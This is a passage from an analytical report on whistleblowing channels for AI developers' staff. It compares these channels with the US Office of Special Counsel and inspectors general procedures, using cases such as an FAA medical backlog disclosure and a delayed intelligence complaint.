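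Companies could answer questions about their reporting channels more easily than outsiders can, but some seem reluctant to be asked. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after the group contacted the company's employees about internal channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when an employee took training on whistleblowing. If so, employees could be marked as potential complainers just for learning how the channel works.

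The fear of reporting internally has some basis. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside the company. Much of this reflects the fact that most people report internally first. But internal reporting does carry an extra risk, because an employer can't punish someone for a confidential letter to a regulator that it doesn't know about. An anonymous channel reduces that risk, though less in a small team.

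### Which figures a developer should publish

The Future of Life Institute gave all nine developers a score of 0 for measuring and reporting how well their channels work. Publishing such figures is common elsewhere. Microsoft releases yearly statistics on its cases, and a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published some figures, according to AIWI. Among companies that specialize in AI, Anthropic has come closest to doing this, by committing to monitor its policy and by informally giving METR some information about the channel's use.

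The number of reports is easy to publish but hard to interpret. NAVEX's customers typically receive about 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees, so a developer with 4,000 staff might expect around 60 a year on all subjects. If it received five, its staff might be unusually well behaved, or they might settle their concerns in ordinary meetings, as OpenAI encourages, or they might not know about the channel or not trust it. Readers can't tell which from the count alone. The table compares two imaginary developers of the same size.

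| Figure for one year | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about safety testing | 2 | 40 |
| Staff who know how to report | 35% | 92% |
| Staff who say they can raise safety concerns without fear | 41% | 78% |
| Reports made anonymously | 1 of 2 | 12 of 40 |
| Reports substantiated | 0 | 11 |
| Median time to a substantive reply | 60 days | 6 days |
| Named reporters who left within a year | 1 of 1 | 3 of 28 |

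Developer A looks safer than Developer B in the first row of the table but worse in almost every other row. Most of its staff don't know how to report a concern, and most are afraid to. Developer B found 11 real problems that it could fix. If about a tenth of Developer B's whole staff leaves each year, three departures among 28 named reporters are not alarming. One departure at Developer A is too few to draw a conclusion from, but its board should ask why the person left.

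The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree in a survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. This question matters most, because people who never file a report can answer it too. A company could influence the answers by having managers ask it, so an outside firm should run the survey and publish the response rate.

A developer should also report how many cases reached the board, how many led to a new test or a delayed release, and how many people complained of retaliation after filing a report. It should count reports about safety testing separately from personnel complaints, which are much more numerous. Otherwise, readers could see a total of 60 reports without knowing that all of them were about expenses and bullying and nobody had reported a bad test.

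Publishing the number and outcomes of reports can expose the people who made them. If there were only two reports in a year, colleagues who read "one report about biological testing, not substantiated" would know exactly who had made it. A developer could instead publish ranges for small numbers and give the exact figures to its directors and an outside auditor. Once the counts are public, managers might also discourage reports to make the company look safe, or log trivial ones so that it seems open to complaints.

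A test using planted reports would be harder to manipulate. With the board's approval, an auditor could submit an invented but realistic report through the anonymous line, such as a claim that a team had excluded its worst runs from a cyber test. The auditor would record how long the company took to reply, whether anyone with technical knowledge read the report, and whether anyone asked for the logs. The auditor would have to reveal the exercise before the company accused a real employee.

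## How the US Office of Special Counsel handles a disclosure

When a federal employee makes a serious report, the agency may have to send its answer to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which judges whether the answer appears reasonable and passes it to the President and Congress. An AI developer that receives a report about a bad test, by contrast, decides for itself whether its answer is good enough. OSC serves federal employees, former employees and job applicants. It has no power over private AI developers, so a tester at OpenAI cannot use it. But its procedure shows how an outsider can check an organisation's investigation of itself, and the files it publishes show where that check is weak.

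A federal scientist who tests AI models could make a disclosure to OSC. OSC could require her agency to investigate if her managers left the most alarming test runs out of a published result. If the developer left them out, OSC could send her information to a federal agency but could not require the developer to respond.

### Disclosures and retaliation complaints

Suppose the scientist reports the dropped runs and her manager then demotes her. Her report is a disclosure of wrongdoing, and her objection to the demotion is a separate complaint of retaliation. Under the U.S. Code's *Powers and functions of the Office of Special Counsel*, OSC itself investigates the complaint, but it only receives, reviews and forwards the disclosure.

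OSC can negotiate with the agency over the demotion or ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment disputes, to suspend or reverse it. OSC must also keep her informed and show her its proposed findings at least 10 days before it closes an investigation. OSC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 282 favorable outcomes in retaliation cases in the year to September 2025, including settlements, temporary suspensions of an agency's action and discipline for managers. In one case, an agency paid $600,000 to a former chief financial officer who said it had dismissed them for complaining to its leaders, its inspector general and Congress.

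Whether the agency corrects the published test result depends on the disclosure, which follows a separate procedure.

### The 45-day decision

Section 1213 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives OSC 45 days, up from 15 before 2017, to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information reveals wrongdoing. Wrongdoing covers violations of laws or rules, gross mismanagement or waste of money, abuses of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to the public.

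This test is stricter than reasonable belief. The scientist needs only a reasonable belief for the law to protect her from retaliation, so she keeps that protection even if OSC closes her disclosure. During the review, OSC may not reveal her name without her consent unless it decides that doing so is necessary because of an imminent danger to the public or an imminent crime.

If OSC finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it must send the information to the head of the agency and require an investigation. If it doesn't, it may still pass the information on with the whistleblower's consent. In that case, the agency must state what it is doing and when it will finish, but it doesn't have to submit a full report. If OSC doesn't pass the information on, it must give the whistleblower its reasons and list other offices that might help.

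### The agency's report and OSC's answer

The agency head has 60 days to investigate and report, or longer if OSC agrees in writing. The agency is therefore investigating itself, though it may give the work to its inspector general or to another office with some independence. Its head must review and sign the report, which has to include:

- a summary of the information that led to the investigation;
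- a description of how the agency investigated;
- a summary of the evidence it obtained;
- a list of any violations or apparent violations;
- any action it has taken or plans to take, such as changing its rules, disciplining someone or restoring an employee's position.

OSC then gives the whistleblower a copy of the agency's report, and she has 15 days to comment. Her comments are valuable because she may be the only reader outside the agency who knows which logs the investigators should have checked. If the agency has referred evidence of a crime to the Attorney General, OSC cannot show her the report, so she loses the chance to comment.

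OSC decides whether the agency's report contains everything the law requires and whether its findings appear reasonable. If OSC needs more information, it can ask the agency for a supplementary report. It then sends the reports, the whistleblower's comments and its own view to the President and the congressional committees that oversee the agency, and normally puts copies in a public file.

If the agency misses its reporting deadline, OSC must send the original information to the President and Congress with a note that the agency did not submit its report. OSC did this after former Transportation Secretary Mary Peters did not report on allegedly unsafe modifications to hundreds of emergency helicopters, according to FEDweek's *OSC Refers Transportation Whistleblower Matter to Congress, White House*.

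### What OSC cannot do

OSC cannot investigate the disclosure. It can ask the scientist's agency why it left out certain runs, but it has no authority under section 1213 to interview her colleagues or search their files. It also cannot order the agency to correct the result, rerun the test or discipline anyone. If OSC finds the agency's report unreasonable, it can tell the President and Congress and then close the case.

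This division of work is practical. OSC had about 123 staff in 2025 and received disclosures about mines, hospitals, prisons and laboratories. It could not employ experts in all of these fields, but each agency already has the experts and the records. The drawback is that the people who control the evidence may also be at fault.

An agency that investigates itself can still confirm a disclosure. Employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration told OSC that the agency had labelled active mines in US Pacific territories "abandoned", which let it avoid compulsory inspections. The agency's own investigation substantiated this and found that the agency had misled Congress about its inspection rates.

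### How many disclosures lead to an investigation

OSC's figures show how few disclosures reach an agency head. The percentages compare each year's referrals with the disclosures OSC received that year.

| Fiscal year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures received | 928 | 1,237 | 1,757 | 2,535 |
| Referred to an agency head for investigation | 27 (2.9%) | 19 (1.5%) | 28 (1.6%) | 23 (0.9%) |
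| Decided after the 45-day deadline | 6 | 3 | 19 | 78 |
| Agency reports sent to the President and Congress | 74 | 70 | 43 | 49 |
| Agency substantiated at least part | 45 | 44 | 34 | 30 |
| Agency substantiated nothing | 29 | 26 | 8 | 17 |

The 30 substantiated cases in 2025 mostly come from referrals in earlier years, so they are not comparable with that year's 23 referrals. About six in ten of the reports OSC sent on in 2025 substantiated at least one allegation. This suggests that OSC chooses its referrals fairly well, but it is not evidence about the disclosures OSC closed.

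In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) calls its speed exceptional because it met the 45-day limit in 97% of cases in 2025. It may be fast because it closes nearly everything at intake. Fewer than 1% of its 2,573 timed decisions that year were referrals, so the 97% almost entirely measures how quickly OSC decides not to require an investigation.

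OSC also reports that it made 98% of its referrals on time, but this cannot be right as described. One late referral would reduce the figure to 96%, whether the total was 23 or the 27 given elsewhere in the budget document.

None of this proves that OSC closes good cases to save time. Many disclosures may be vague, outside its authority or about matters too minor to qualify. OSC may have passed some of the others to agencies informally, and the table leaves those out. In 2022, when OSC had far fewer disclosures to read, it was already closing the great majority without a referral.

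The trend is more worrying than any single year because disclosures have nearly tripled since 2022, while referrals have stayed between 19 and 28 a year. At the 2022 referral rate, OSC would have referred about 74 disclosures in 2025. Either the newer disclosures are much weaker, or the Disclosure Unit, with about ten people, can manage only about two dozen referrals a year, however many good cases it receives. Someone would have to reread a sample of the closed files to find out which.

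The deadline also covers only the first stage. OSC's table has no row for agency reports that arrive after 60 days. OSC does time the last stage, which took an average of 97 days in 2025, but it counts only from when a case is ready to close, so a case can meet both targets and still take years.

### The FAA's medical certificates

A disclosure about the Federal Aviation Administration took more than two years from referral to closure. Brett Wyrick, its Deputy Federal Air Surgeon, reported that the agency had too few doctors to check whether pilots and air traffic controllers were fit to work. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Recognizes FAA Whistleblower with Outstanding Public Servant Award* (2026) later identified him as the whistleblower.

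A private doctor examines each pilot and can issue a medical certificate on the spot. The FAA then has 60 days to reverse the decision or ask for more information. If it does neither, the certificate stands, and the agency can revoke it only through legal action. Wyrick alleged that delays had left about 1,200 pilots with certificates they might not qualify for. He also said that long waits discouraged pilots from admitting illness, that slow clearances could worsen a shortage of controllers, and that FAA leaders had offered no incentives to recruit doctors.

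| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 4, 2024 | OSC refers the disclosure to the Transportation Secretary and asks for a report by March 2 |
| December 3, 2024 | The department sends the FAA's report, nine months after the original due date |
| July 3, 2025 | OSC sends follow-up questions |
| February 26, 2026 | The department sends the answers |
| March 31, 2026 | Wyrick comments on them |
| May 21, 2026 | OSC writes to the President and closes the case |

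The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) required investigators in its *Request for Investigation* (2024) to interview the whistleblower at the start, as it does whenever a whistleblower agrees to be named. The Transportation Department gave the investigation to an FAA office with legal authority to investigate safety disclosures impartially. Its two investigators interviewed Wyrick, six employees of the medical office and two managers.

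The FAA's *Report of Investigation* (2024) substantiated none of the four allegations. Private doctors issued 445,613 certificates in fiscal year 2023, and software flagged 37,558 of them for checking. Junior staff resolved nearly all of these. The investigators calculated that only 200 to 401 reached the FAA's own doctors, or about one a month for each of 30 doctors. They concluded that a shortage of doctors had not caused the delays. They also saw no danger to the public, because few certificates needed a long review and pilots must not fly when they know they are unfit.

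OSC's follow-up questions exposed an error in this calculation. The investigators had confused the share of cases that junior staff resolved with the share they passed on. The FAA corrected the number of cases reaching doctors to between 401 and 602 in its *Supplemental Information* (2026).

Another answer undermined the report more seriously. The FAA's doctors also decide cases in which a private doctor has declined to issue a certificate and left the decision to the agency. They reviewed 29,750 of these in fiscal year 2023, taking an average of 152 days per case. With 30 doctors, that is more than 80 cases a month each, while the original report had counted one. The FAA warned that the figures may not be exact because its computer system was not designed to produce them, but no plausible error would explain so large a difference.

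### OSC's disagreement with the FAA

OSC usually tells the President that an agency's findings appear reasonable, as it did in *OSC File No. DI-25-000095* (2025), about an Army depot in Texas. In *OSC File No. DI-24-000224* (2026), however, it rejected the FAA's conclusion that the delays posed no safety risk. OSC noted that the FAA had sent 479 certificates to its lawyers for possible revocation and had never considered whether slow clearances prolonged the shortage of controllers. It also repeated Wyrick's point that the FAA did not dispute that hundreds of pilots had been flying when they might not have been medically qualified.

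OSC was right to reject the FAA's reasoning. The danger depends on how many unfit pilots are flying and what they fly, and having hundreds of thousands of healthy pilots doesn't reduce it. A developer would make the same mistake if it called a model safe because only 0.1% of test runs gave dangerous help. The FAA's reliance on pilots to ground themselves was also weak, since its own report cited press accounts of pilots hiding illnesses.

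But OSC did not establish how serious the danger was. A flagged certificate may contain only a clerical error, and a referral for possible revocation does not prove that a pilot is unfit. The FAA also pointed out that a review can lawfully take longer than 60 days if a pilot must supply more information. It is also unclear where the figure of 1,200 came from. OSC described it as the number of pending enforcement actions, while the FAA's investigators understood from Wyrick that it came from certificates flagged by software. An independent doctor could have answered much of this by reading the 479 files, but OSC has no power to send one.

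### The new doctors

The FAA hired more doctors despite denying that there was a safety problem. In its letter, OSC credits the FAA with adding 26, from 52 to 78. By the FAA's own figures, the increase so far is smaller, from 57 doctors in September 2024 to 72 in February 2026, with six more in the hiring process. The FAA also hired a contractor to collect documents for controllers' cases and gave pilots clearer instructions on what to bring to an examination.

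In comments published by the Office of Special Counsel, Wyrick reported that the number of cases waiting more than a year had fallen from 873 at the end of 2024 to 3 in March 2026.

It is hard to tell how much of this his disclosure caused. The FAA began advertising for doctors in May 2024, after OSC's referral but before the report was finished. Government Executive's *FAA surges medical staff after whistleblower alleges issues with certifying pilots* (2026) notes that the hiring began under President Biden and continued under President Trump, who exempted the doctors from a federal hiring freeze. Wyrick mostly credits the FAA's new leaders and calls the earlier investigation "little more than lip service". The referral probably helped by bringing the shortage to the department's attention, but the agency also needed more doctors because it was hiring so many controllers.

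OSC's publicity makes the case look simpler than it was. Its press release *Whistleblower Disclosure Highlights FAA Medical Certification Backlogs and Airspace Safety Concerns* (2026), issued the same day as the letter, reports the FAA's finding of no danger but omits that OSC had rejected it. When OSC gave Wyrick an award in July, it announced that the FAA's investigation had "confirmed" his allegations, although the FAA had found the opposite. The letter and the agency's report are better sources for how a case ended.

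The case also shows a weakness in OSC's statistical table, which records whether the *agency* substantiated a disclosure. The table would presumably count Wyrick's as unsubstantiated, even though OSC disagreed and the agency fixed much of the problem. A developer that published only its own verdicts on staff reports would mislead readers in the same way.

### Leadership since 2025

The value of OSC's judgment depends on how willing it is to contradict the government. By law, the President may remove the Special Counsel only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger, a Biden appointee, without alleging any of these. Dellinger sued, but dropped the case in March after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect.

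Trump then made Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also the acting head of OSC. Charles Baldis, a former aide to Senator Grassley, ran the office for Greer from April 2025. Trump's first choice for the permanent post, Paul Ingrassia, withdrew in October 2025 because he lacked Republican votes after Politico published chat messages attributed to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Special Counsel Nominee Withdraws in Rare Trump Loss*.

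Trump nominated Baldis on May 20, 2026 (Bogardus, *Trump picks new head for special counsel's office*, 2026). Baldis appeared before a Senate committee in June with ten other nominees and received no individual questions (Federal News Network, *Trump administration faces bipartisan pushback as lawmakers vet a slew of nominees*, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, objected that the FBI had not finished Baldis's background check. The Senate confirmed him in August.

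Critics, including the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), say OSC has lost its independence. In *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, POGO objects that OSC reversed its position on the mass dismissal of probationary employees and now argues that agencies may dismiss them with few restrictions. POGO also cites an analysis that found a "stunning decrease" in oversight, with OSC referring only 27 of 2,535 disclosures in 2025 and cutting its annual target for referrals from 60 to 20 in two years.

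The reversal in OSC's target is stronger evidence than the number of referrals. OSC referred only 19 disclosures in 2023 and 28 in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so the number barely changed while the total grew. It had also missed its target of 60 by a wide margin. Still, OSC expects its caseload to stay at record levels, so it has little reason to aim for fewer referrals than it made the year before.

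CREW, another watchdog group, asked Baldis in *Outstanding Complaints regarding Hatch Act Violations by Senior Political Appointees* (2026) to resolve several complaints that senior Trump appointees had broken the Hatch Act, which limits political activity by federal employees. The letter shows that the complaints were still open, but not why.

Baldis rejects the criticism. In Government Executive (2026), he called fiscal year 2025 one of OSC's most successful years and warned that inaccurate claims discourage employees from using their rights. He attributed some complaints to people disappointed by the outcome of their cases and to third parties with a stake in them. In his *Prepared Statement* (2026) for his Senate hearing, he promised to enforce the law without regard to partisanship. He has since also claimed some of the strongest results in the agency's history for fiscal year 2026,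 despite a shutdown that sent staff home for 43 days (Baldis, *OSC delivered record results for federal employees in fiscal 2026*).

His claim about 2025 is true of the volume of work. OSC closed 9,536 cases of all kinds, up from 5,854 in 2024, with slightly fewer staff. But it obtained favorable outcomes for employees in only 295 cases of retaliation and other unlawful treatment, down from 318, even though it closed 6,210 such complaints, up from 3,768. This may be partly because of a surge in complaints about the mass dismissals, which OSC had decided were lawful.

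The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears OSC's retaliation cases, has also changed. Trump dismissed Cathy Harris, a Democratic member, and both remaining members are Republicans, according to FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*. The third seat is vacant.

The FAA letter is weak evidence of OSC's independence, though Baldis could cite it as proof that the office still contradicts agencies. The findings he rejected dated from the Biden administration, and the whistleblower praised Trump's appointees for solving the problem. Rejecting a report signed by one of those appointees would be better evidence.

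Congress also requires OSC to conduct an annual survey of the people who contact it, asking whether they learned their rights and were satisfied with their treatment. OSC did not conduct the survey in fiscal year 2025, because its approval to collect the data had expired.

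## How inspectors general investigate

An inspector general (IG) can interview a whistleblower's colleagues and search the agency's files, which OSC cannot do. If the federal scientist reports the dropped test runs to her agency's IG, investigators who don't answer to her managers can get the logs and question the people who left the runs out. A developer's compliance team can also get logs and question staff, but it works for the executives whose decisions it may have to examine.

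### The design of the 1978 Act

The Inspector General Act of 1978 places an inspector general (IG) inside the agency, close to its records and witnesses, and limits the agency's control over investigations. Under the current version of the Act, *Inspectors General* in the U.S. Code, the President appoints the IG with the Senate's consent, based on integrity and ability and without regard to political affiliation. Only the agency head or deputy may supervise the IG, and neither may block an investigation or a subpoena. Congress made a few exceptions, such as letting the Defense Secretary stop an investigation to protect national security, which could affect a report about military AI.

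| Feature | What it is meant to prevent | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Managers choosing a friendly investigator, or punishing a tough one | The IG may still lack technical experts, though the law allows hiring them from outside |
| Separate line in the President's budget | An agency quietly starving the office of money | Congress can still approve too little |
| Access to all agency records | Managers withholding embarrassing files | The agency can delay |
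| Subpoenas for documents | Contractors and other outsiders refusing to hand over evidence | Most IGs cannot compel testimony |
| Direct access to the agency head | Middle managers filtering bad news | The head may be the problem |
| Reports to Congress | The agency head burying a finding | Congress may do nothing |

The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* lets an inspector general (IG) see any agency record about the programs the IG oversees, unless Congress has expressly limited that access. If officials unreasonably refuse, the IG must report the refusal to the agency head, which achieves little when the head ordered it. The IG can then turn only to Congress, because the law does not allow IGs to subpoena federal agencies.

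Inspectors general can subpoena documents and data held outside the government. *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018), a report by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, backed a bill to let them compel testimony as well, but most still can't. An agency can generally discipline an employee who refuses an interview, but an official who resigns beforehand can usually decline it.

IGs report to Congress twice a year as well as to the agency head, who could otherwise ignore a serious problem. When an IG recommends a correction, the U.S. Code allows any member of Congress to request the document and requires the IG to post it online within three days unless another law forbids disclosure.

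### From the hotline to a decision

The IGs' joint council, CIGIE, sets common rules that each member office must build into its own procedures. CIGIE's *Quality Standards for Investigations* (2025) requires an office to evaluate every complaint and then investigate it, refer it to another authority, or take no further investigative action. An office that decides not to investigate must record the decision in the case file.

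The Intelligence Community Inspector General oversees programs across the 18 US intelligence agencies and offices, and the office's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes this stage. In the six months to March 2026, the hotline handled 1,177 new contacts, including 318 complaints, and the office referred 134 complaints elsewhere. Staff clarify each allegation, identify possible witnesses and find out whether other evidence exists. They may then conduct a preliminary review, a few quick steps to test the claim. In the scientist's case, they could compare the number of runs in the logs with the number in the published result.

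A hotline tip can lead to an inspection of an office or program instead of an investigation of a person. After one tip, the same IG inspected the office that keeps the intelligence director's staff working in an emergency. Managers accepted all nine recommendations and had already made several corrections in response to early feedback. The scientist's IG could likewise inspect the whole testing program, which might get the published score corrected sooner than an inquiry into who dropped the runs.

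### Planning, evidence and interviews

When the office opens an investigation, it considers which rule someone may have broken and what would prove it. CIGIE's earlier standards required a formal written plan, but the 2025 version dropped that requirement. This was a mistake, because a plan written at the start lets a later reader check whether the investigators examined the logs they meant to examine.

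The rules on evidence are stricter. Investigators must lawfully obtain all known relevant material and keep a record of who has held it, and they should check that it is genuine. They must be open to evidence that clears the accused and include any they find in the report. When they rely on a specialist, they should assess whether that person is competent and impartial, which would probably rule out an engineer from the team that dropped the runs.

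CIGIE lists interviews with complainants, witnesses and the accused among the techniques investigators can use, but does not require all of them in every case. OSC is more insistent on interviewing the whistleblower, as it was in the FAA case. IG investigators must record each interview or write it up, give suspects the appropriate legal warnings, and honor requests for confidentiality as far as the law allows.

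A supervisor must review each case at least once a quarter, and each office must define timeliness in measurable terms. But the Homeland Security IG had set no such measure and spent more than three years on each of 39 of 73 retaliation cases, according to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection*.

### The report and the agency's response

The final report must state the facts and the rules at issue, and documents in the case file must support its findings. For an audit or inspection, an IG normally sends the agency a draft and includes the agency's response in the final report. CIGIE's investigation standards have no equivalent step and, unlike OSC's procedure, don't give the complainant a chance to comment. The scientist might therefore learn only from the final report that investigators had used the wrong logs.

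The agency head has six months to decide how to act on an audit's recommendations and 12 months from the report to complete that action. If the agency misses the second deadline, the IG must list the matter in every semiannual report until the action is complete. These deadlines apply to audits, so a recommendation from a misconduct investigation may have no deadline.

Inspectors general vary widely in how much they publish about each case. The Department of War Inspector General, also known as the Defense Department IG, published a separate report, *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2026), on one case at an Army recreation office in California. The Intelligence Community IG publishes only a few lines on each case. It counts two of its 11 completed investigations as substantiated and nine as unsubstantiated or unfounded, but these entries show that it partly substantiated one of the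 nine, a retaliation complaint. Judging by the case numbers, six of the 11 dated from 2022 or 2023.

### What counts as independent

CIGIE requires investigators to be independent in fact and in appearance. It describes three kinds of impairment:

- *Personal*, such as a friendship, a financial interest, a fixed opinion or an earlier role in managing the program under investigation.
- *External*, such as interference with staff, money, access to records, the choice of witnesses or the scope of the inquiry.
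- *Organisational*, when the investigator reports to the unit under investigation.

Several arrangements at AI developers would not meet this standard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would have a personal impairment when reviewing a complaint about a test he had approved. OpenAI's limit on the scope of the outside Hugging Face review would be an external impairment.

The Intelligence Community Inspector General has a legal right of direct access to information but often lacks the technical means to use it. Its staff must therefore ask the agencies for records, sometimes through units "closely associated with or even led by subjects" of the inquiry. The office reported substantial delays and warned that this arrangement creates opportunities for concealment. An investigator at an AI developer would have the same problem if they had to rely on the evaluation team to export its own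 logs. Read-only access to the original logs would avoid this.

### The route for secret matters

People who work with classified information can't send it to an ordinary congressional office, so Congress gave employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors a separate way to report an "urgent concern" to its intelligence committees. Urgent concerns include serious or flagrant problems, abuses or breaches of law in running an intelligence activity. The concern must involve national security and be more than a disagreement about policy.

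The employee first submits the complaint to the Intelligence Community IG, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the IG sends it to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who has seven days to forward it to the committees. If the IG does not find an urgent complaint credible, the employee may still take it to the committees, but must first tell the IG and get the DNI's instructions on how to do so securely.

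An employee of an AI developer could use this route if, for example, an intelligence agency relied on the company's model to select surveillance targets and someone had skipped testing the model's error rate. A dangerous result from a commercial model would not qualify, because it does not concern an intelligence activity.

The complainant's employer also affects how an IG can handle a report. In one recent case, a complainant alleged that a defence contractor had used top-secret information to make products for sale to foreign militaries. The IG could not treat the report as an urgent concern because the complainant's employer was neither an intelligence agency nor a contractor to one. The IG instead sent the matter to the Defense Department IG and two law enforcement agencies. An employee with a security clearance should therefore check which agency signed their employer's contract before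 choosing this route.

Few complaints reach Congress. The IG received seven in the six months to March 2026 and forwarded none. Two complainants were ineligible, one withdrew, one case remained open, and the IG decided that the other three complaints did not describe an urgent concern.

Those three decisions reveal a weakness in the procedure. The IG found one complaint not urgent partly because witnesses contradicted it and no records supported it. Those are reasons to doubt that the complaint is credible, not that it would be urgent if true. According to the IG's published account of the process, a complaint that isn't urgent goes no further, but an urgent complaint that isn't credible can still go to Congress. An IG who treats weak evidence as a lack of urgency therefore denies people with weak evidence the legal right to go to Congress. In another of the three cases, more evidence arrived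 after the 14 days had passed, and the IG could pursue it only under the office's general powers.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, who was Director of National Intelligence until June 2026, took more than eight months to reach Congress. It alleged that, for political purposes, someone had restricted a highly classified intelligence report and an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), written by the complainant's lawyers, gives the fullest chronology and quotes the inspector general's letter to Congress.

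| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The whistleblower sends the IG a one-page complaint |
| May 21 | The whistleblower completes the filing, including classified evidence |
| June 4 | Acting IG Tamara Johnson decides that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but can't tell whether they are credible |
| June 6 | The whistleblower asks to contact Congress, and the IG's office asks Gabbard's acting general counsel for security instructions |
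| June 9 | After new evidence, Johnson finds the claim about the restricted report not credible and still can't assess the claim about the lawyers |
| October 16 | Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide, takes over as IG |
| November 21 | The whistleblower's lawyers write to Gabbard through the IG's office |
| December 4 | Fox raises the request with Gabbard |
| February 2, 2026 | Fox makes the complaint available to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in Congress and the senior members of its intelligence committees |

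Gabbard's office denied withholding the complaint. According to The Washington Times (2026), her general counsel, Jack Dever, wrote that neither IG had found the allegations credible, and he blamed the whistleblower for putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form. He also argued that the law sets no deadline for security instructions in such a case. Fox attributed the delay to the complexity of the complaint, a government shutdown and the change of IG. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* reports that, by Fox's account, Gabbard first heard of the request on December 4.

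The whistleblower's lawyers accuse Gabbard of deliberate obstruction. They say their client kept the most sensitive material out of the original page and added it only when the IG's investigators asked for it. They also point out that the IG's office asked for the instructions at least monthly from June.

Dever was right that the seven-day deadline never took effect, because no IG found the complaint credible. But Johnson rejected only the claim about the restricted report, and her finding did not affect the whistleblower's right to go to Congress, as Fox himself told the committees. Fox also argued that the complaint could hardly have been urgent, because the IG's office closed it administratively in June, according to CBS News, but the closure does not show how serious the allegations were.

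Gabbard may well not have known about the request before December, because the IG's office had sent its requests to her office's lawyer and the November letter went through the IG. Her office was still responsible for much of the delay, since its lawyer had the request from June. Her account also does not explain the later delay. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), the whistleblower still had no instructions on February 24, almost 12 weeks after Gabbard met with Fox. This is good evidence that her office failed to do what the law required within a reasonable time, but it does not prove that she meant to obstruct the complaint.

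The Gang of Eight received a heavily redacted complaint and asked for the intelligence report behind it. Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, which normally protects the President's discussions with advisers. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, called this unprecedented. Without the report or a secure way to meet the whistleblower, they had little basis for judging whether the complaint was true. Members of Congress would have the same difficulty judging a complaint about a classified AI test if they couldn't see the logs.

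The case also raised doubts about the IG's independence. On May 9, while the complaint was pending, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the IG's office. Mark Greenblatt, the Interior Department's IG until January 2025, criticised that move in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, along with Fox's appointment as IG soon after advising Gabbard. Gabbard's spokeswoman said Kirk was part of the transition team and had found the IG's office politicised. Nobody has shown that he handled the complaint. Newsday reports that Fox told Congress he would not have considered the complaint urgent, but he respected his predecessor's decision and delivered it. Congress would therefore probably never have seen it if Fox had been IG in June.

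Congress could fix the procedure by giving the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) a week to issue security instructions and letting the inspector general arrange a secure meeting if none arrive. The Project On Government Oversight wants to go further and let whistleblowers approach the intelligence committees directly. The DNI would then no longer control the timing, but the committees would need a safe way to receive material that some of the inspector general's own staff may not be cleared to read.

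### When an inspector general can reach an AI developer

An agency's inspector general (IG) can investigate a company that sells to the agency, though no IG oversees the AI industry. Suppose a developer promises in a contract with the Energy Department that it has tested a model for cyber risk, but one of its testers knows the company skipped the test. She can tell the department's IG, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 can protect her from retaliation for doing so. The IG can question the officials who manage the contract and subpoena the company's logs. If the evidence supports her, the IG can refer the case to prosecutors or recommend that the government stop buying from the company.

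An inspector general's (IG's) power to subpoena a developer depends on the connection to the agency's work. If the developer skipped a test on a consumer model that the agency never bought, the IG would struggle to justify a subpoena. The IG also can't delay a model's release or, in most agencies, make the company's engineers testify.

A contractor's employee can face retaliation from the government agency as well as the employer. In one case, an employee alleged that two government officials had cut off computer access and urged the contractor to end the employee's contract. The Intelligence Community IG closed the case without substantiating the allegation. An AI developer that depends on a large government contract might give in to such a request. A bill to strengthen protection for contractors' staff, S.874, has passed the Senate and won unanimous approval from a House committee, according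 to POGO.

### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general (IGs). Each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and the agencies then cut off their access to buildings and computers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Under a 2022 amendment, a President who removes an IG must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to the case, but Trump gave neither. Eight of the IGs sued, including those for the Defense, Labor and Health departments.

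The administration argued that the Act does not make a President wait 30 days after notifying Congress before removing an IG, and that limits on removing IGs violate the President's constitutional power over the executive branch. Eric Soskin, a former Transportation Department IG, supported the administration in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), arguing that the Constitution lets a President remove officials at will, with only narrow exceptions that do not cover IGs. The White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

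Critics reply that the Act lets the President remove any IG with only notice and an explanation. The President doesn't have to show misconduct. The notice gives Congress time to ask whether the President is removing the IG to end an investigation.

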